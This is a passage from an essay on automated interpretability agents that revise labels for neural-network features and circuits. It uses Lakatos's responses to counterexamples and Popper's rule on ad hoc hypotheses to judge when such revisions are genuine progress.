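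A pairwise comparison would settle whether revision helps on average. The researchers would choose one revision in advance, such as the last, and score it and the original on the same new prompts. If revision made no difference, each would win half of the time, however similar the two labels were. With 1,500 features, chance would typically move the result by only 1.3 percentage points. To test whether the feedback helps or whether any second attempt would do, the researchers could also have the model reword the original label without seeing any test results, then compare the revised label with the reworded one.

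In a test with GPT-4o mini, InterpAgent made 13 model calls per feature instead of one and cost 34 times as much, though still less than a cent per feature.

### Circuits with published answers and with known ones

For circuits, researchers can compare an agent's explanation with what people have already worked out. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 six circuits from earlier studies. The agent could see which tokens a component attended to and which next words its output favoured. It could also replace the component's output with the output it gave on a different prompt and see how the model's answer changed. In each round, the agent listed three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments. It averaged 4.5 rounds per component.

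In the one-shot baseline, the same Claude model used in the agent received a fixed set of results from the same tools and wrote an explanation straight away. GPT-5 judged how often each system's explanations matched the published ones. The agent did about as well as the baseline, with no consistent advantage.

Haklay and colleagues doubt that this comparison is a fair test, partly because the published answers are not always right. In Pythia-160M, earlier researchers had labelled one attention head a "previous-token" head, which attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this pattern. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that described this head accurately could score lower for disagreeing with the published label.

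Memorisation is another problem. Claude could list the components and roles of the well-known GPT-2 circuit that completes sentences with the right name without running any experiments. Both systems did much worse when the researchers mixed enough scrambled data into the experimental results, so Claude was not relying on memory alone. Still, several rounds of experiments can add less when the model has already memorised the answer.

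They also argue that comparing final answers misses the value of the process. The agent designed new prompts to test whether its hypotheses generalised, which the baseline could not do, and the scoring did not count this. That is a fair criticism of scoring against published answers, but a better process should eventually produce better explanations, and some other measure should detect them.

Their own alternative measure does not show a consistent advantage for the agent either. It tests whether heads that a system has grouped together are interchangeable, by swapping their weights and measuring how much the model's output changes, so it needs no published answers. The agent's groups scored higher on average than the baseline's in two of five tasks and lower in three, with large variation between runs.

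*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) avoided both problems by using 84 small circuits built from known programs. Its agent, HYVE, observes a component, proposes a role for it and tests the proposal by intervening on the component. If the result refutes the proposal, HYVE tries another, up to three.

They ran HYVE with newer models, both with and without the stage that tests and revises its hypotheses. The scores below are the share of circuits whose overall task the agent described correctly.

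| Model | With testing and revision | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 0.25 | 0.24 |

This is the clearest evidence that a loop can help, because the correct answers are known and the rest of the system stays the same. The gains for GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3-Coder, about three circuits and one circuit respectively, are too small to mean much.

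HYVE's result may differ from Haklay and colleagues' because the two baselines leave out different things. Removing HYVE's testing stage removes both the evidence from interventions and the chance to revise, whereas Haklay and colleagues' one-shot baseline already had results from interventions. Some of HYVE's gain may therefore come from better evidence, whether or not the agent gathers it over several rounds.

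A loop also depends on the quality of its tests. Human raters judged GPT-5.4's test designs the soundest of the four models', but only 52% of its code runs succeeded, compared with 93% for Claude. Other tests ran but checked the wrong thing. In one circuit, a component only detected spam keywords, but the agent hypothesized that it combined information from earlier tokens. The planned test did not examine that part of the hypothesis, so no result could have corrected the mistake.

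Success on small artificial circuits may not carry over to ordinary models. On a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers, human raters judged eight of Claude's ten descriptions correct, six of GPT-5.4's and one of Gemini's. Gemini had scored highest on the artificial circuits, but here it often described signals as causes of the answer when they only accompanied it.

### The errors that revision corrects

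The best-supported benefit of revision is correcting labels that are too broad or lack an important condition. SAGE narrowed "negative contractions" to "can't", and InterpAgent added French as a condition to a label about technology. The large gains in generative accuracy fit this pattern, since text generated from an overly broad label fails to activate the feature.

Activation feedback can also replace labels that are simply wrong. *SAEExplainer* describes a feature that GPT-5 had labelled as third-person verbs ending in "-s". A sentence written from that label did not activate the feature. A text written from the trained model's label, film titles containing the word "Hates", activated it more strongly than the maximum Neuronpedia had recorded. For circuits, Khan and colleagues' results suggest that interventions can correct mistaken ideas about what a component does, at least when the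 agent designs and runs the tests properly.

There is much less evidence that revision corrects omissions. SAGE, LINE and *SAEExplainer* test labels mainly on examples generated from those labels, which cannot reveal what the labels leave out. Omissions lower a label's correlation with real activations, because the label predicts no activity on some inputs that do cause it. Those correlations improved by only 0.07 on average for SAGE and by 0.05 to 0.10 for NeuronScope, and neither study separates omissions from other errors.

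The scores also don't show how a loop revised a label after each counterexample. Adding "except banjos" could improve a label's score by as much as identifying a property that banjos lack.

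## Lakatos's five responses to a counterexample

Both of those revisions deal with the banjo sentence, but only the second explains it. Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) studied the same difference in mathematics. He was a philosopher who fled his native Hungary in 1956 and became a professor of logic in London (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Imre Lakatos*, 2016). *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (Lakatos, 1963) is the first part of a four-part essay, later a book (1976), that follows one theorem through a long series of counterexamples. The essay is a classroom dialogue in which pupils named after Greek letters attack and defend the theorem, and footnotes identify the mathematicians who made the same arguments. The teacher's verdicts are the best guide to Lakatos's own opinions, although the pupils sometimes correct the teacher.

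### Euler's formula and the hollow cube

The theorem is about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces, such as cubes and pyramids. In 1750, Leonhard Euler noticed that V − E + F = 2, where V is the number of vertices (corners), E the number of edges and F the number of faces. A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, so V − E + F = 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Euler thought the formula held for every polyhedron.

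Lakatos uses a proof that goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy in 1811. It has three steps.

1. Imagine that the polyhedron is hollow, with a surface of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. V and E stay the same and F falls by one, so the flat network should have V − E + F = 1. For the cube, 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total does not change. The cube's five remaining squares need five diagonals, and 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
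3. Remove the triangles one by one. Each removal takes away either one face and one edge, or one face, two edges and one vertex. The total again stays the same, and the last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

Simon Lhuilier published a counterexample soon afterwards. In a friend's mineral collection, he had seen crystals with other crystals inside them. A cube with a cubic hollow inside it has twice as many vertices, edges and faces as an ordinary cube, so the total is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

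The hollow cube also shows that the proof fails at step 1. Its surface has two separate pieces, an outer cube and an inner one. If we remove a face from either piece, the other is still closed and will not lie flat.

Lakatos calls a case a global counterexample if it contradicts the theorem and a local one if it breaks a step of the proof. The hollow cube is both. The ordinary cube is only a local counterexample, because taking a triangle from the middle of its flat network removes a face but no edge or vertex, which step 3 does not allow for. The formula is still true of the cube, so only the proof needs repair.

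### The five responses

The simplest response is surrender. A pupil called Gamma argues that one counterexample refutes a conjecture as well as ten would, so the class should scrap it and start again. Surrender takes the evidence seriously but discards a formula that is right for many solids, and a proof that could show why it fails for others. The teacher thinks this loss is unnecessary and compares the proof to Columbus's voyage, which missed India but found something interesting.

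Monster-barring keeps every word of the theorem and rejects the counterexample. Delta, another pupil, insists that the hollow cube is not a polyhedron, because a polyhedron is a single surface and the hollow cube has two surfaces. The French mathematician Ernest de Jonquières made much the same argument in 1890. Delta responds to each later counterexample by adding a new requirement to the definition of a polyhedron.

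| Counterexample | V − E + F | What Delta then requires of a polyhedron |
|---|---|---|
| A cube with a cubic hollow | 4 | It is a surface, so the hollow cube counts as two polyhedra |
| Two tetrahedra that share one edge | 3 | Exactly two polygons meet at each edge |
| Two tetrahedra that share one vertex | 3 | A path can link any two polygons without passing through a vertex |
| A solid with 12 star-shaped faces | −6 | The edges of a polygon meet only at its vertices |
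| A picture frame | 0 | Through any point in space, some plane cuts the solid in a single polygon |
| A cylinder | 1 | Every edge has two vertices |

A third pupil, Alpha, sarcastically suggests defining a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2, which would leave nothing to investigate. Monster-barring keeps the wording of the theorem but makes it impossible to refute. The teacher calls the redefinitions "sometimes deft but always ad hoc".

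In exception-barring, the defender admits that the counterexample is genuine and limits the theorem. In the piecemeal version, Beta first claims that the formula holds for all polyhedra without cavities or tunnels. When the teacher mentions the joined tetrahedra, Beta also excludes solids with "multiple structure". That list still omits a small cube sitting on top of a larger one, which has none of the three defects but gives 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. Real mathematicians made the same mistake. Lhuilier and his editor, Joseph Gergonne, seem to have believed that their list of exceptions was complete, but someone noticed the joined tetrahedra twenty years later.

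Beta then tries the other version, strategic withdrawal, and claims only that the formula holds for convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. This narrower claim is probably true, but it leaves out many other polyhedra for which the formula works. An L-shaped block, for example, is not convex but still satisfies the formula (12 − 18 + 8 = 2).

The teacher prefers exception-barring to surrender and monster-barring because it improves the conjecture. But nothing guarantees that a list of exceptions is complete, and a supposedly safe domain may be too small and still contain an exception. Beta also chose both restrictions without using the proof.

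Monster-adjustment reinterprets the counterexample so that it supports the theorem. In the dialogue, Rho sees the solid with 12 star-shaped faces as having 60 triangular faces, 90 edges and 32 vertices, so that 32 − 90 + 60 = 2. Someone could likewise count the hollow cube as two ordinary cubes, each with a total of 2. In 1863, Ludwig Matthiessen found "hidden" edges and faces in solids with tunnels and cavities. This approach keeps both the theorem and the object, but it rules out learning that the theorem is false. Alpha accepts both readings of the star solid and asks why only the convenient one should count. Beta adds that monster-adjustment, like exception-barring, ignores the proof.

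The teacher's own method is lemma-incorporation. A lemma is an intermediate claim that a proof relies on, and the hollow cube refutes the lemma in step 1. The teacher turns that lemma into a condition, so the formula holds for "simple" polyhedra, meaning those that can be stretched flat after losing a face. This gives up the claim about all polyhedra but keeps the proof, and the theorem now includes the reason for its restriction.

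### Why Lakatos preferred lemma-incorporation

The condition "simple" came from asking why one kind of solid could not be flattened, but it also excludes the joined tetrahedra, the picture frame and the star solid, almost every one of which Beta had to exclude separately. A revision based on the step that failed can therefore handle counterexamples that nobody has thought of yet.

The small cube on top of a larger one is simple, so it refutes the revised theorem too. This time the fault is in step 2. The top of the larger cube is a ring around the base of the smaller one, and a single diagonal across a ring adds an edge without dividing the face in two. The teacher adds a second condition, that every diagonal must divide its face in two. Beta had guessed that the condition would require triangular faces, which shows how easy it is to misidentify the broken step without studying the proof.

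The proof can also extend the theorem to new cases. Cauchy's argument works just as well for a globe with a map drawn on it, provided that no country or sea forms a ring, although nobody would have called a globe a polyhedron. Later in the essay, the pupils build a more general formula from the way that surfaces fit together. In simple cases, each tunnel lowers the total by 2, each ring-shaped face raises it by 1, and the totals of separate surfaces add up. The picture frame should therefore give 2 − 2 = 0, the cube on a cube 2 + 1 = 3, and the hollow cube 2 + 2 = 4. The hollow cube began as an exception and ended as a case that the theory gets exactly right. (Gamma dismisses the rule for cavities as trivial, so even in the dialogue not everyone is impressed.)

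The responses can overlap. Beta points out that a careful exception-barrer studies the proof before choosing a restriction, and the teacher sees nothing wrong with starting from convex polyhedra and later discovering that the proof never uses convexity. *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (2013) counts a sixth method, "proofs and refutations", which in Lakatos's essay extends lemma-incorporation by using the proof to look for further counterexamples.

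### Setting a failed test aside

Lakatos was writing about mathematics and did not apply his five responses to feature labels, but some of the parallels are close. For example, SAGE surrenders an explanation when repeated tests fail. This is reasonable if texts that fit the explanation activate the feature no more often than near misses do. If they activate it much more often, the explanation is probably close to the truth and worth narrowing.

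SAGE's "refute" outcome is harder to classify. SAGE keeps the contradicted explanation and tries a different test. After the banjo sentence, a good second test would be "She tuned the violin". If that activates the feature, the problem is the banjo and not the rest of the sentence, and the loop has begun to narrow down which step is broken.

A poor second test would be an unrelated sentence about stringed instruments. Suppose the feature responds only to violins and guitars, and 40% of the sentences that a model writes about stringed instruments mention one of them. If a loop accepted the label at its first success, the false label would survive three more attempts 1 − 0.6³ = 78% of the time. SAGE partly guards against this by keeping a record of every test and activation, and its reviewer's instructions call for at least two or three tests per explanation and a check for contradictions.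 But the reviewer has to move to a conclusion after three rounds, even if the evidence is still unclear. The best sign that "refute" has worked is a final label that explains the original failure.

Setting a failure aside permanently is monster-barring, which has some defenders. In the last part of Lakatos's essay, a pupil called Pi argues that early writers on polyhedra never had hollow cubes or picture frames in mind. Pi concludes that Delta was stating what everyone had already meant, and that the critics had changed the meaning of "polyhedron". Pi still ranks lemma-incorporation higher, because monster-barring adds nothing to what the theorem covers. *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (2023) describes a similar defense of monster-barring by the philosopher Ian Dove, who holds that it can be a legitimate part of answering objections to a proof.

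*Justifying Definitions in Mathematics* (2013) distinguishes the monster-barrer, who denies that the case is a counterexample, from the exception-barrer, who admits that it is one and excludes it. With feature labels, the denial is sometimes correct, because some apparent counterexamples are measurement errors. For instance, a judge model may have misread the label, or the test text may be garbled.

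But a researcher could give the same excuse for any inconvenient result. *Mathematical Monsters* (2019) notes that people outside mathematics also win arguments by adjusting definitions to exclude counterexamples, which is often called the "no true Scotsman" fallacy. One safeguard is to apply the same exclusion criterion to passed and failed tests. Suppose a label passes 12 of 20 tests, or 60%. A researcher checks only the eight failures, judges six of the texts unnatural and removes them, which raises the pass rate to 12 of 14, or 86%. A second researcher, who has not seen the activations, judges all 20 texts and finds a quarter of the passes and a quarter of the failures unnatural. Removing these leaves 9 passes out of 15, which is still 60%, so the first researcher's improvement came from checking only the failures.

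A vague label makes monster-barring easier. *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* observes that monster-barring and monster-adjustment exploit vagueness in definitions. Han and colleagues suggest that testing might change the label "technical terms" to "technical discussions in formal contexts". If a text that seems to fit the second label doesn't activate the feature, someone can always say that the text wasn't formal enough. Deciding which texts fit the label before measuring any activations prevents this.

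Keeping a record of excluded tests also helps. Pease, Lawrence and colleagues (2017), in *Lakatos-style collaborative mathematics through dialectical, structured and abstract argumentation*, developed a computational model of exchanges like those in Lakatos's classroom. The model treats the responses as moves in a dialogue game, represents them as arguments that support or attack one another, and computes which arguments currently stand. A revision loop could do the same. "The banjo sentence is garbled" would then be an explicit claim that another model could challenge, and the counterexample would count again if the claim failed. The record would show only which claims have survived the arguments so far, so finding out whether the feature responds to banjos would still require a measurement.

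### Exceptions, spillover and second meanings

SAGE's published labels include clear cases of exception-barring. One label for a feature in an early layer of Qwen3-4b covers "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong". It excludes plurals, other German cities ending in "-stadt", and near misses such as "Amsterdam" and "hamster". The label gives no reason for these exclusions. Spelling alone can't be the reason, because the plural "hamstrings" contains every letter of "hamstring" in the same order. The difference might come from how the model splits the words into tokens, which a researcher could check by running the tokenizer. If so, a rule about tokens could replace the list, and it would make predictions about words that SAGE never tried.

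Another label shows exception-barring at its best. Neuronpedia described a feature in Gemma-2-2b as being about multithreading (code that runs several tasks at once), especially the "locks" that stop the tasks from interfering with each other. SAGE tested the word in ordinary prose, with sentences such as "He turned the lock on the door." The feature did not respond, so SAGE's label covers locks in code but not in natural language. Because this exception has a clear boundary, it predicts that the feature will also not respond to sentences about canal locks or locks of hair, which a list of failed sentences could not predict.

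SAGE also withdraws to a smaller, safer domain. Neuronpedia described one feature of GPT-OSS-20b as responding to land-based contexts such as habitats and ecosystems. SAGE's label covers the word "terrestrial" and its fragments, with a weak response to "aquatic" when the two words appear in the same list. The narrower label may well be right. The risk, as with convex polyhedra, is that the smaller domain leaves out cases that belong, and tests written from the narrow label won't find them. A better check would use sentences about land animals that avoid the word "terrestrial". If none of them activates the feature, the withdrawal was justified.

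The closest parallel to monster-adjustment is the use of the word "spillover" in several of SAGE's labels. It reinterprets an activation that doesn't fit the explanation as a side effect of one that does. For example, a feature for "sudden" and "suddenly" is also active on the comma and the word "was" in "Suddenly, there was ...", which SAGE attributes to spillover. This is plausible, because a language model's representation of each token carries information about the tokens before it. It is also easy to test, since the activation on the comma should disappear if we replace "Suddenly" with "Yesterday", but remain if we keep "Suddenly" and change the words after the comma.

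The label for the "can't" feature is less informative because it includes "occasional spillover" without specifying where the spillover occurs. Almost any unexpected activation can count as spillover, so the phrase protects the label from false negatives without predicting any of these activations.

A loop can also respond to a counterexample by giving the feature a second meaning. If the stringed-instrument feature is active on a sentence about an archer's bowstring, the loop can keep the first label and add another for archery. In Lakatos's terms, this is a form of exception-barring, because it keeps the original claim and handles the awkward case separately. SAGE treats a feature as polysemantic when it accepts several explanations that do not overlap. Many features do have more than one meaning, so the second meaning is often a real discovery.

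Adding a meaning can also be a way to escape a counterexample, because a loop that is allowed to add one for every failure can fit any set of texts. The feature that responds to "hamstring" and "Armstrong" has a second accepted explanation, the word "amnesty". Although "amnesty" looks unrelated, all four words that activate the feature contain an "m" followed closely by "st". SAGE may have found two triggers, or it may have described one trigger twice. A second meaning is more believable if it predicts activation on new texts that have nothing in common with the first meaning. "Archery" should cover more than the one sentence that prompted it, and the feature should stay inactive on a text about the only thing the two subjects share, such as a piece of string.

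### What can stand in for the proof

The analogy is weakest for lemma-incorporation, the response Lakatos valued most. Cauchy's proof gives reasons for Euler's formula, so a counterexample to the formula can be traced to a faulty reason. The label "stringed instruments" comes with no reasons, so the banjo sentence can't be traced to one.

An account of the mechanism could take the place of the proof. The text passes through the tokenizer, the tokens activate features in earlier layers, and the weights combine those signals into the activation that the label describes. Researchers can check each of these stages separately. Suppose they find that the stringed-instrument feature depends mainly on two earlier features, one for concert music (c) and one for stringed instruments (s), each either 0 or 1, and that its activation is

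a = max(0, 3c + 4s − 5).

A sentence about a violin in a concert hall gives 3 + 4 − 5 = 2. The banjo sentence has s = 1 but c = 0, so the sum is −1 and the activation is zero. The false assumption is that a stringed instrument is enough on its own. Adding the missing condition to the label gives "stringed instruments in concert music", which predicts that a banjo concerto will activate the feature and that a violin at a barn dance will not. "Stringed instruments, except banjos" predicts the opposite in both cases, so two sentences would be enough to choose between the labels.

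Some of SAGE's labels already include a small part of a mechanism. In one, a feature for words ending in "m" has occasional spillover on "em" inside words "due to tokenization". Mentioning tokenization makes the spillover claim testable, because it implies that the activation depends on where the tokenizer splits the word. In another, a feature responds to both "Recreational" and the Spanish or Portuguese word "Recreativo", with peaks on fragments such as "creat". A label based on fragments can extend to words that a label about leisure would miss, much as Cauchy's proof extended Euler's formula to globes.

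Unlike a proof, even a good mechanism may have no short description, and it rests on measurements, so a failure may be due to noise or to a small input that the researchers left out. Pi does not mind the lack of a short description in mathematics and welcomes replacing everyday concepts with ones taken from proofs, just as biologists stopped calling whales fish. But people read feature labels to find out what a network is doing, and a label that only restates weights and token boundaries would not help them much. A rougher label may be more useful, provided it comes with a list of its known failures.

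Looking for the mechanism after the failure is also dangerous, as Lakatos illustrates with the cylinder. The cylinder satisfies both of the teacher's conditions as stated, but its total is 1 instead of 2. Alpha replies that the proof had always relied on further assumptions that were too obvious to mention. Other pupils object that Alpha once mocked Delta for producing hidden clauses in the same way. The teacher answers that Alpha's mistake was to think the list of conditions was ever complete.

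Hidden conditions are even easier to find afterwards in a neural network. Suppose an earlier layer has 16,000 features, each active on 1% of sentences, independently of the others. About 160 will be active on a given violin sentence, and about 158 of those will be inactive on the banjo sentence. Any of the 158 could be mistaken for the missing condition. More sentences would shorten the list, but an intervention is a more direct test. If the researchers switch on the concert-music feature while the network reads the banjo sentence, the stringed-instrument feature should become active. Switching on most of the other candidates should not activate it.

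## What makes a revision ad hoc

People usually call a condition "ad hoc" (Latin for "for this") if someone added it only to get rid of a counterexample. Molière mocked this kind of explanation in his seventeenth-century play *The Imaginary Invalid*, where doctors say opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Similarly, we could say that the stringed-instrument feature doesn't respond to banjos because it is insensitive to them. This fits the evidence but doesn't help us predict whether the feature responds to other stringed instruments, such as ukuleles.

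Ad hoc revisions are hard to tell from good ones because both are often responses to counterexamples. Lakatos tried to explain the difference in an essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970). He started from a rule that the philosopher Karl Popper had proposed in the 1930s.

### Popper's rule

Popper held that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observations. But a theory can rarely predict anything without auxiliary hypotheses, which are assumptions about things like instruments and starting conditions. A scientist can always blame a failed prediction on one of these assumptions.

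Lakatos imagines a physicist who uses Newton's theory to calculate the path of a newly discovered planet, but the planet deviates from that path. The physicist suggests that a second, unseen planet is pulling the first one off course. A new telescope finds no second planet, so the physicist suggests that a dust cloud is hiding it. A satellite finds no cloud, so the physicist again keeps Newton's theory, this time by suggesting that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments.

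Popper limits such rescues with a rule in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934). As Maher puts it in *Popper on Auxiliary Hypotheses*, scientists may blame a failed prediction on an auxiliary hypothesis only if they replace it with one that leads to new testable predictions. The physicist obeys this rule, since astronomers can look for the planet, the cloud and the field, but they never find any of them. According to Lakatos, Popper later ruled out such cases by also requiring that some of the new predictions come true.

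Popper wanted each change to make a theory easier to refute, but this standard is hard to apply to feature labels. Researchers usually score a label as predicting that the feature responds to every text that fits the label and to no others. Every label therefore makes exactly one prediction per text, so none is easier to refute than another. "Violins" would be harder to refute than "stringed instruments" if a label predicted only that the feature responds to the texts that fit it.

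A more useful comparison is between the old label's predictions, h(x), and the new label's, h′(x). The revision has changed the predictions for the texts in the set

D = {x : h′(x) ≠ h(x)}.

Let K be the texts that the loop has already tested and close copies of them. The revision's new predictions are its predictions for texts in D but not in K. If there are none, the revision has only written the known failures into the label.

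### Lakatos's conditions for progress

Lakatos thought that Popper's rule needed a larger setting, which he called a research programme. A programme is a series of theories that share a hard core of claims its supporters have decided not to give up. When predictions fail, they instead revise a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses. In Newton's programme, the core consists of the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. The belt includes the number of planets, their masses and the way the atmosphere bends their light. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the belt has two opposite roles, because it is needed to derive testable predictions from the core and also protects the core when those predictions fail.

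A programme also has a plan for developing its theories, which Lakatos called its positive heuristic. Newton, for example, began with a single point-like planet circling a fixed sun. He then let the sun move, added more planets, turned the points into balls and finally let the planets attract one another. Lakatos stresses that Newton did not make the early changes in response to failed predictions. Newton already knew that the first models were false and roughly how he would have to replace them.

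A change to a theory is fully progressive, on Lakatos's account, if it meets four conditions:

1. The new version predicts facts that the old version made improbable or ruled out.
2. It keeps what the old version got right.
3. Observations confirm at least some of its new predictions.
4. The change fits the programme's plan and is more than an unrelated claim added to the theory.

Anyone can compare the two versions and see immediately whether the revised one makes new predictions, but confirming those predictions may take years. Lakatos therefore asks for new predictions at every step and for confirmation only now and then. He calls a series of theories progressive if it keeps making new predictions and some of them succeed, and degenerating if it doesn't.

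A revision can be ad hoc in three senses, by failing the first, third or fourth condition. Elie Zahar, a colleague of Lakatos who developed his ideas, used the same three senses in 1973 and described the last as a change that goes against the spirit of the programme. The historical examples below are from Lakatos.

| Why the revision is ad hoc | Historical example | Example for the stringed-instrument feature |
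|---|---|---|
| It predicts nothing new | Galileo's theory that objects on Earth naturally move in circles, which ruled out nothing that earlier theories had allowed | "Stringed instruments, except in the sentence 'She tuned the banjo'" |
| Its new predictions all fail | The 1924 theory of Bohr, Kramers and Slater that energy is conserved only on average | "Stringed instruments in concert music", if the feature is silent on a banjo concerto and active on a violin at a barn dance |
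| Some new predictions succeed, but the change does not fit the programme's plan | Planck's first radiation formula (1900), which Planck himself regarded as a lucky guess until he found a physical meaning for it | "Stringed instruments, except banjos, and also bicycle bells", if the feature happens to respond to bicycle bells |

The bicycle bells are an example of the tacking paradox, in which adding an unrelated claim to a theory can produce a new and successful prediction without explaining the original failure. Lakatos needed the fourth condition to exclude such cases, but it is the hardest to apply because someone has to judge what the programme's plan was.

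For labels, the plan could be a fixed order of checks that the researchers write down before they see any failures. A loop might first test whether the tokenizer splits the words differently, then whether the preceding words matter, and finally whether the subject does.

### Two ways to repair the "n't" label

The label "negative contractions with n't" is a good test case, because Han and colleagues found that its feature doesn't activate on "won't" or "don't". Revision A could keep the original label and list the exceptions, giving "n't, except won't and don't". Revision B is "can't", the core of SAGE's own label. Both fit the three contractions whose results we know, but they make different predictions for others.

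| Text contains | Original label | Revision A | Revision B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "won't" or "don't" (known to be silent) | active | silent | silent |
| "isn't" | active | active | silent |
| "couldn't" | active | active | silent |
| "can't" with a curly apostrophe | active | active | active |

Revision A differs from the original label only on "won't" and "don't", so it makes no new predictions. If the feature turned out to be active on "isn't" and "couldn't", Revision A would be the more accurate of the two revisions, and its list of exceptions would be correct but unexplained. It would still not be progressive, because the original label had already predicted those results.

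Revision B predicts silence on "isn't", "couldn't" and at least ten other contractions, such as "hasn't" and "wouldn't", where the original label predicts activity. If a loop has not yet tested these words, revision B makes a new prediction about each one. Silence on them would make revision B progressive, and revision B would keep the original label's success with "can't".

Predicting that a feature will be inactive is normally easy, since most features are inactive on nearly all text. Revision B would deserve no credit for predicting inactivity on the word "bicycle", because the original label predicts the same. Inactivity on "isn't" is informative because the original label predicted that the feature would activate there.

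"Couldn't" also helps test revision B against a third label, "contractions about being unable to do something", which fits the known results too. Both labels predict that the feature is inactive on "isn't", but only the third predicts that it is active on "couldn't". If both of the third label's predictions are correct, revision B has one successful new prediction and one new counterexample, and the third label is the better choice.

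The curly apostrophe cannot help us choose between these labels, because they all predict that the feature will be active on it. SAGE's full label also describes the feature as robust to changes in orthography, so its tests may have included different apostrophes. If the feature were inactive on the curly apostrophe, that would still be useful evidence against every label and would suggest that the tokenizer matters.

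Revision A does predict that other sentences with "won't" will not activate the feature, but Lakatos would not count this as a new fact. He remarks that going from one white swan to "all swans are white" is no progress if it leads only to finding more white swans. The other sentences are still worth testing, because the exception might apply to only one sentence.

To make revision A progressive, we would have to say what "won't" and "don't" have in common. Both often express refusals or prohibitions, as in "I won't go" and "Don't touch that". The label "n't, except in refusals and prohibitions" predicts no activation on "You mustn't touch that", which neither the original label nor revision A does. If that prediction were correct, we would have learned something new from the exceptions.

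### Can a fact support a hypothesis that it helped to shape?

For Lakatos, "won't" and "don't" support neither revision, because both were already known. Philosophers have disagreed for centuries about whether this matters. Leibniz wrote in 1678 that a hypothesis deserves the greatest praise, short of proof, for predicting the results of experiments that nobody has tried. John Stuart Mill objected in 1843 that a fact should count equally whether it was discovered before or after the theory. John Maynard Keynes later argued that a theory's probability depends only on the theory and the evidence, so the date of the evidence cannot matter.

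Part of the disagreement was about what makes a prediction new. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, notes that early writers commonly held that a hypothesis could predict only facts discovered after it was proposed. Zahar and others proposed instead that a fact is new for a hypothesis if nobody used it to build the hypothesis. On this view, the slow shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for decades, can support Einstein's theory of gravity as long as Einstein did not adjust the theory to fit it.

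Zahar's version suits revision loops better. A research team may have stored a feature's activations on a million texts before writing any label. Those results are all old, but the one for "isn't" can still test a label if the explaining model never saw it. The set K should therefore contain only the texts that influenced the label and their close copies, not every text already measured. Researchers can identify those texts exactly from the loop's log, which they couldn't do from a scientist's memory.

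Most people do seem to care about the difference. *State of the field*, a survey of the debate, describes a scientist who already has the data and pretends to have predicted them. The pretence looks like a way of claiming support that the theory hasn't earned, which makes sense only if prediction gives more support than accommodation. (Accommodation means building a hypothesis to fit facts that one already has.)

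Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), propose that accommodation, which means building a hypothesis to fit data already in hand, is a defective method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. A hypothesis that overfits matches the accidents of the data used to build it as well as the real pattern, so it does badly on other data.

Suppose a loop tests its label on ten texts and may add one exception to the label for each failure. The revised label can match all ten results whatever they are, so the match is no evidence that the label is right. Now suppose the loop stops revising its label after six texts. A match on the other four is evidence for the label, because a label no better than a coin toss on those texts would match all four only (1/2)⁴, or about 6%, of the time.

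But a third loop might see all ten results and have only five words for its label. It could not list many exceptions, so a perfect match would again be evidence for the label, even though the loop had predicted none of the results. Hitchcock and Sober's proposal is more helpful than a flat rule against accommodation because it focuses on how freely the loop can adjust a label to fit the evidence.

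A close fit does not always lead to poor prediction either. *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses "benign" cases in machine learning where a model fits noisy data exactly and still does well on new data. A label with many exceptions might also predict well, but only testing it on new texts can show whether it does.

Dellsén argues that accommodation even has an advantage, because a scientist is less likely to have manipulated or fabricated data that a hypothesis was built to accommodate. Revision loops face a milder version of this problem. The activations are real, but a loop often writes its own test sentences and can favor its prediction by choosing an easy one. Nobody chose the awkward "won't" sentence to favor revision B. New predictions are therefore most convincing when the test texts come from outside the loop.

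### Neptune, the neutrino and the missing deadline

One objection is that good scientists have saved theories with revisions that looked ad hoc. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory and proposed an unseen planet. In 1846, they found Neptune close to where Urbain Le Verrier had calculated it would be. Le Verrier later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it.

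These cases fit Lakatos's account well. Both proposals predicted something new, so neither was ad hoc in the sense of predicting nothing, but telescopes confirmed only one of them. A rule that banned every rescue of Newton's theory would have prevented the discovery of Neptune.

The neutrino is a harder case. In beta decay, an atomic nucleus emits an electron. Each decay of a given kind should release the same amount of energy. But in 1914 James Chadwick found that the electrons had a continuous range of energies, so some energy seemed to disappear. Niels Bohr was willing to give up the law of energy conservation for individual decays. In 1930, Wolfgang Pauli proposed instead that an unseen particle carried off the missing energy.

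Paul Dirac mocked the neutrino in 1936 as an attempt to make the energy totals balance. But Lakatos points out that Pauli's proposal also implied a sharp upper limit to the electrons' energies, which experiments supported in 1934. Lakatos still found it very doubtful that the neutrino programme was progressive between 1936 and 1950. Physicists detected the particle only in 1956, so anyone who had dropped the idea as soon as it stopped producing new results would have been wrong.

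Lakatos was more tolerant of exceptions than Popper for this reason. He allowed a physicist to say that all bodies obey Newton's laws "except for seventeen anomalous ones", as long as physicists kept treating the seventeen as problems to solve. By this standard, revision A is reasonable as a temporary label, but not if the loop stops there and outputs the exceptions as a finished explanation.

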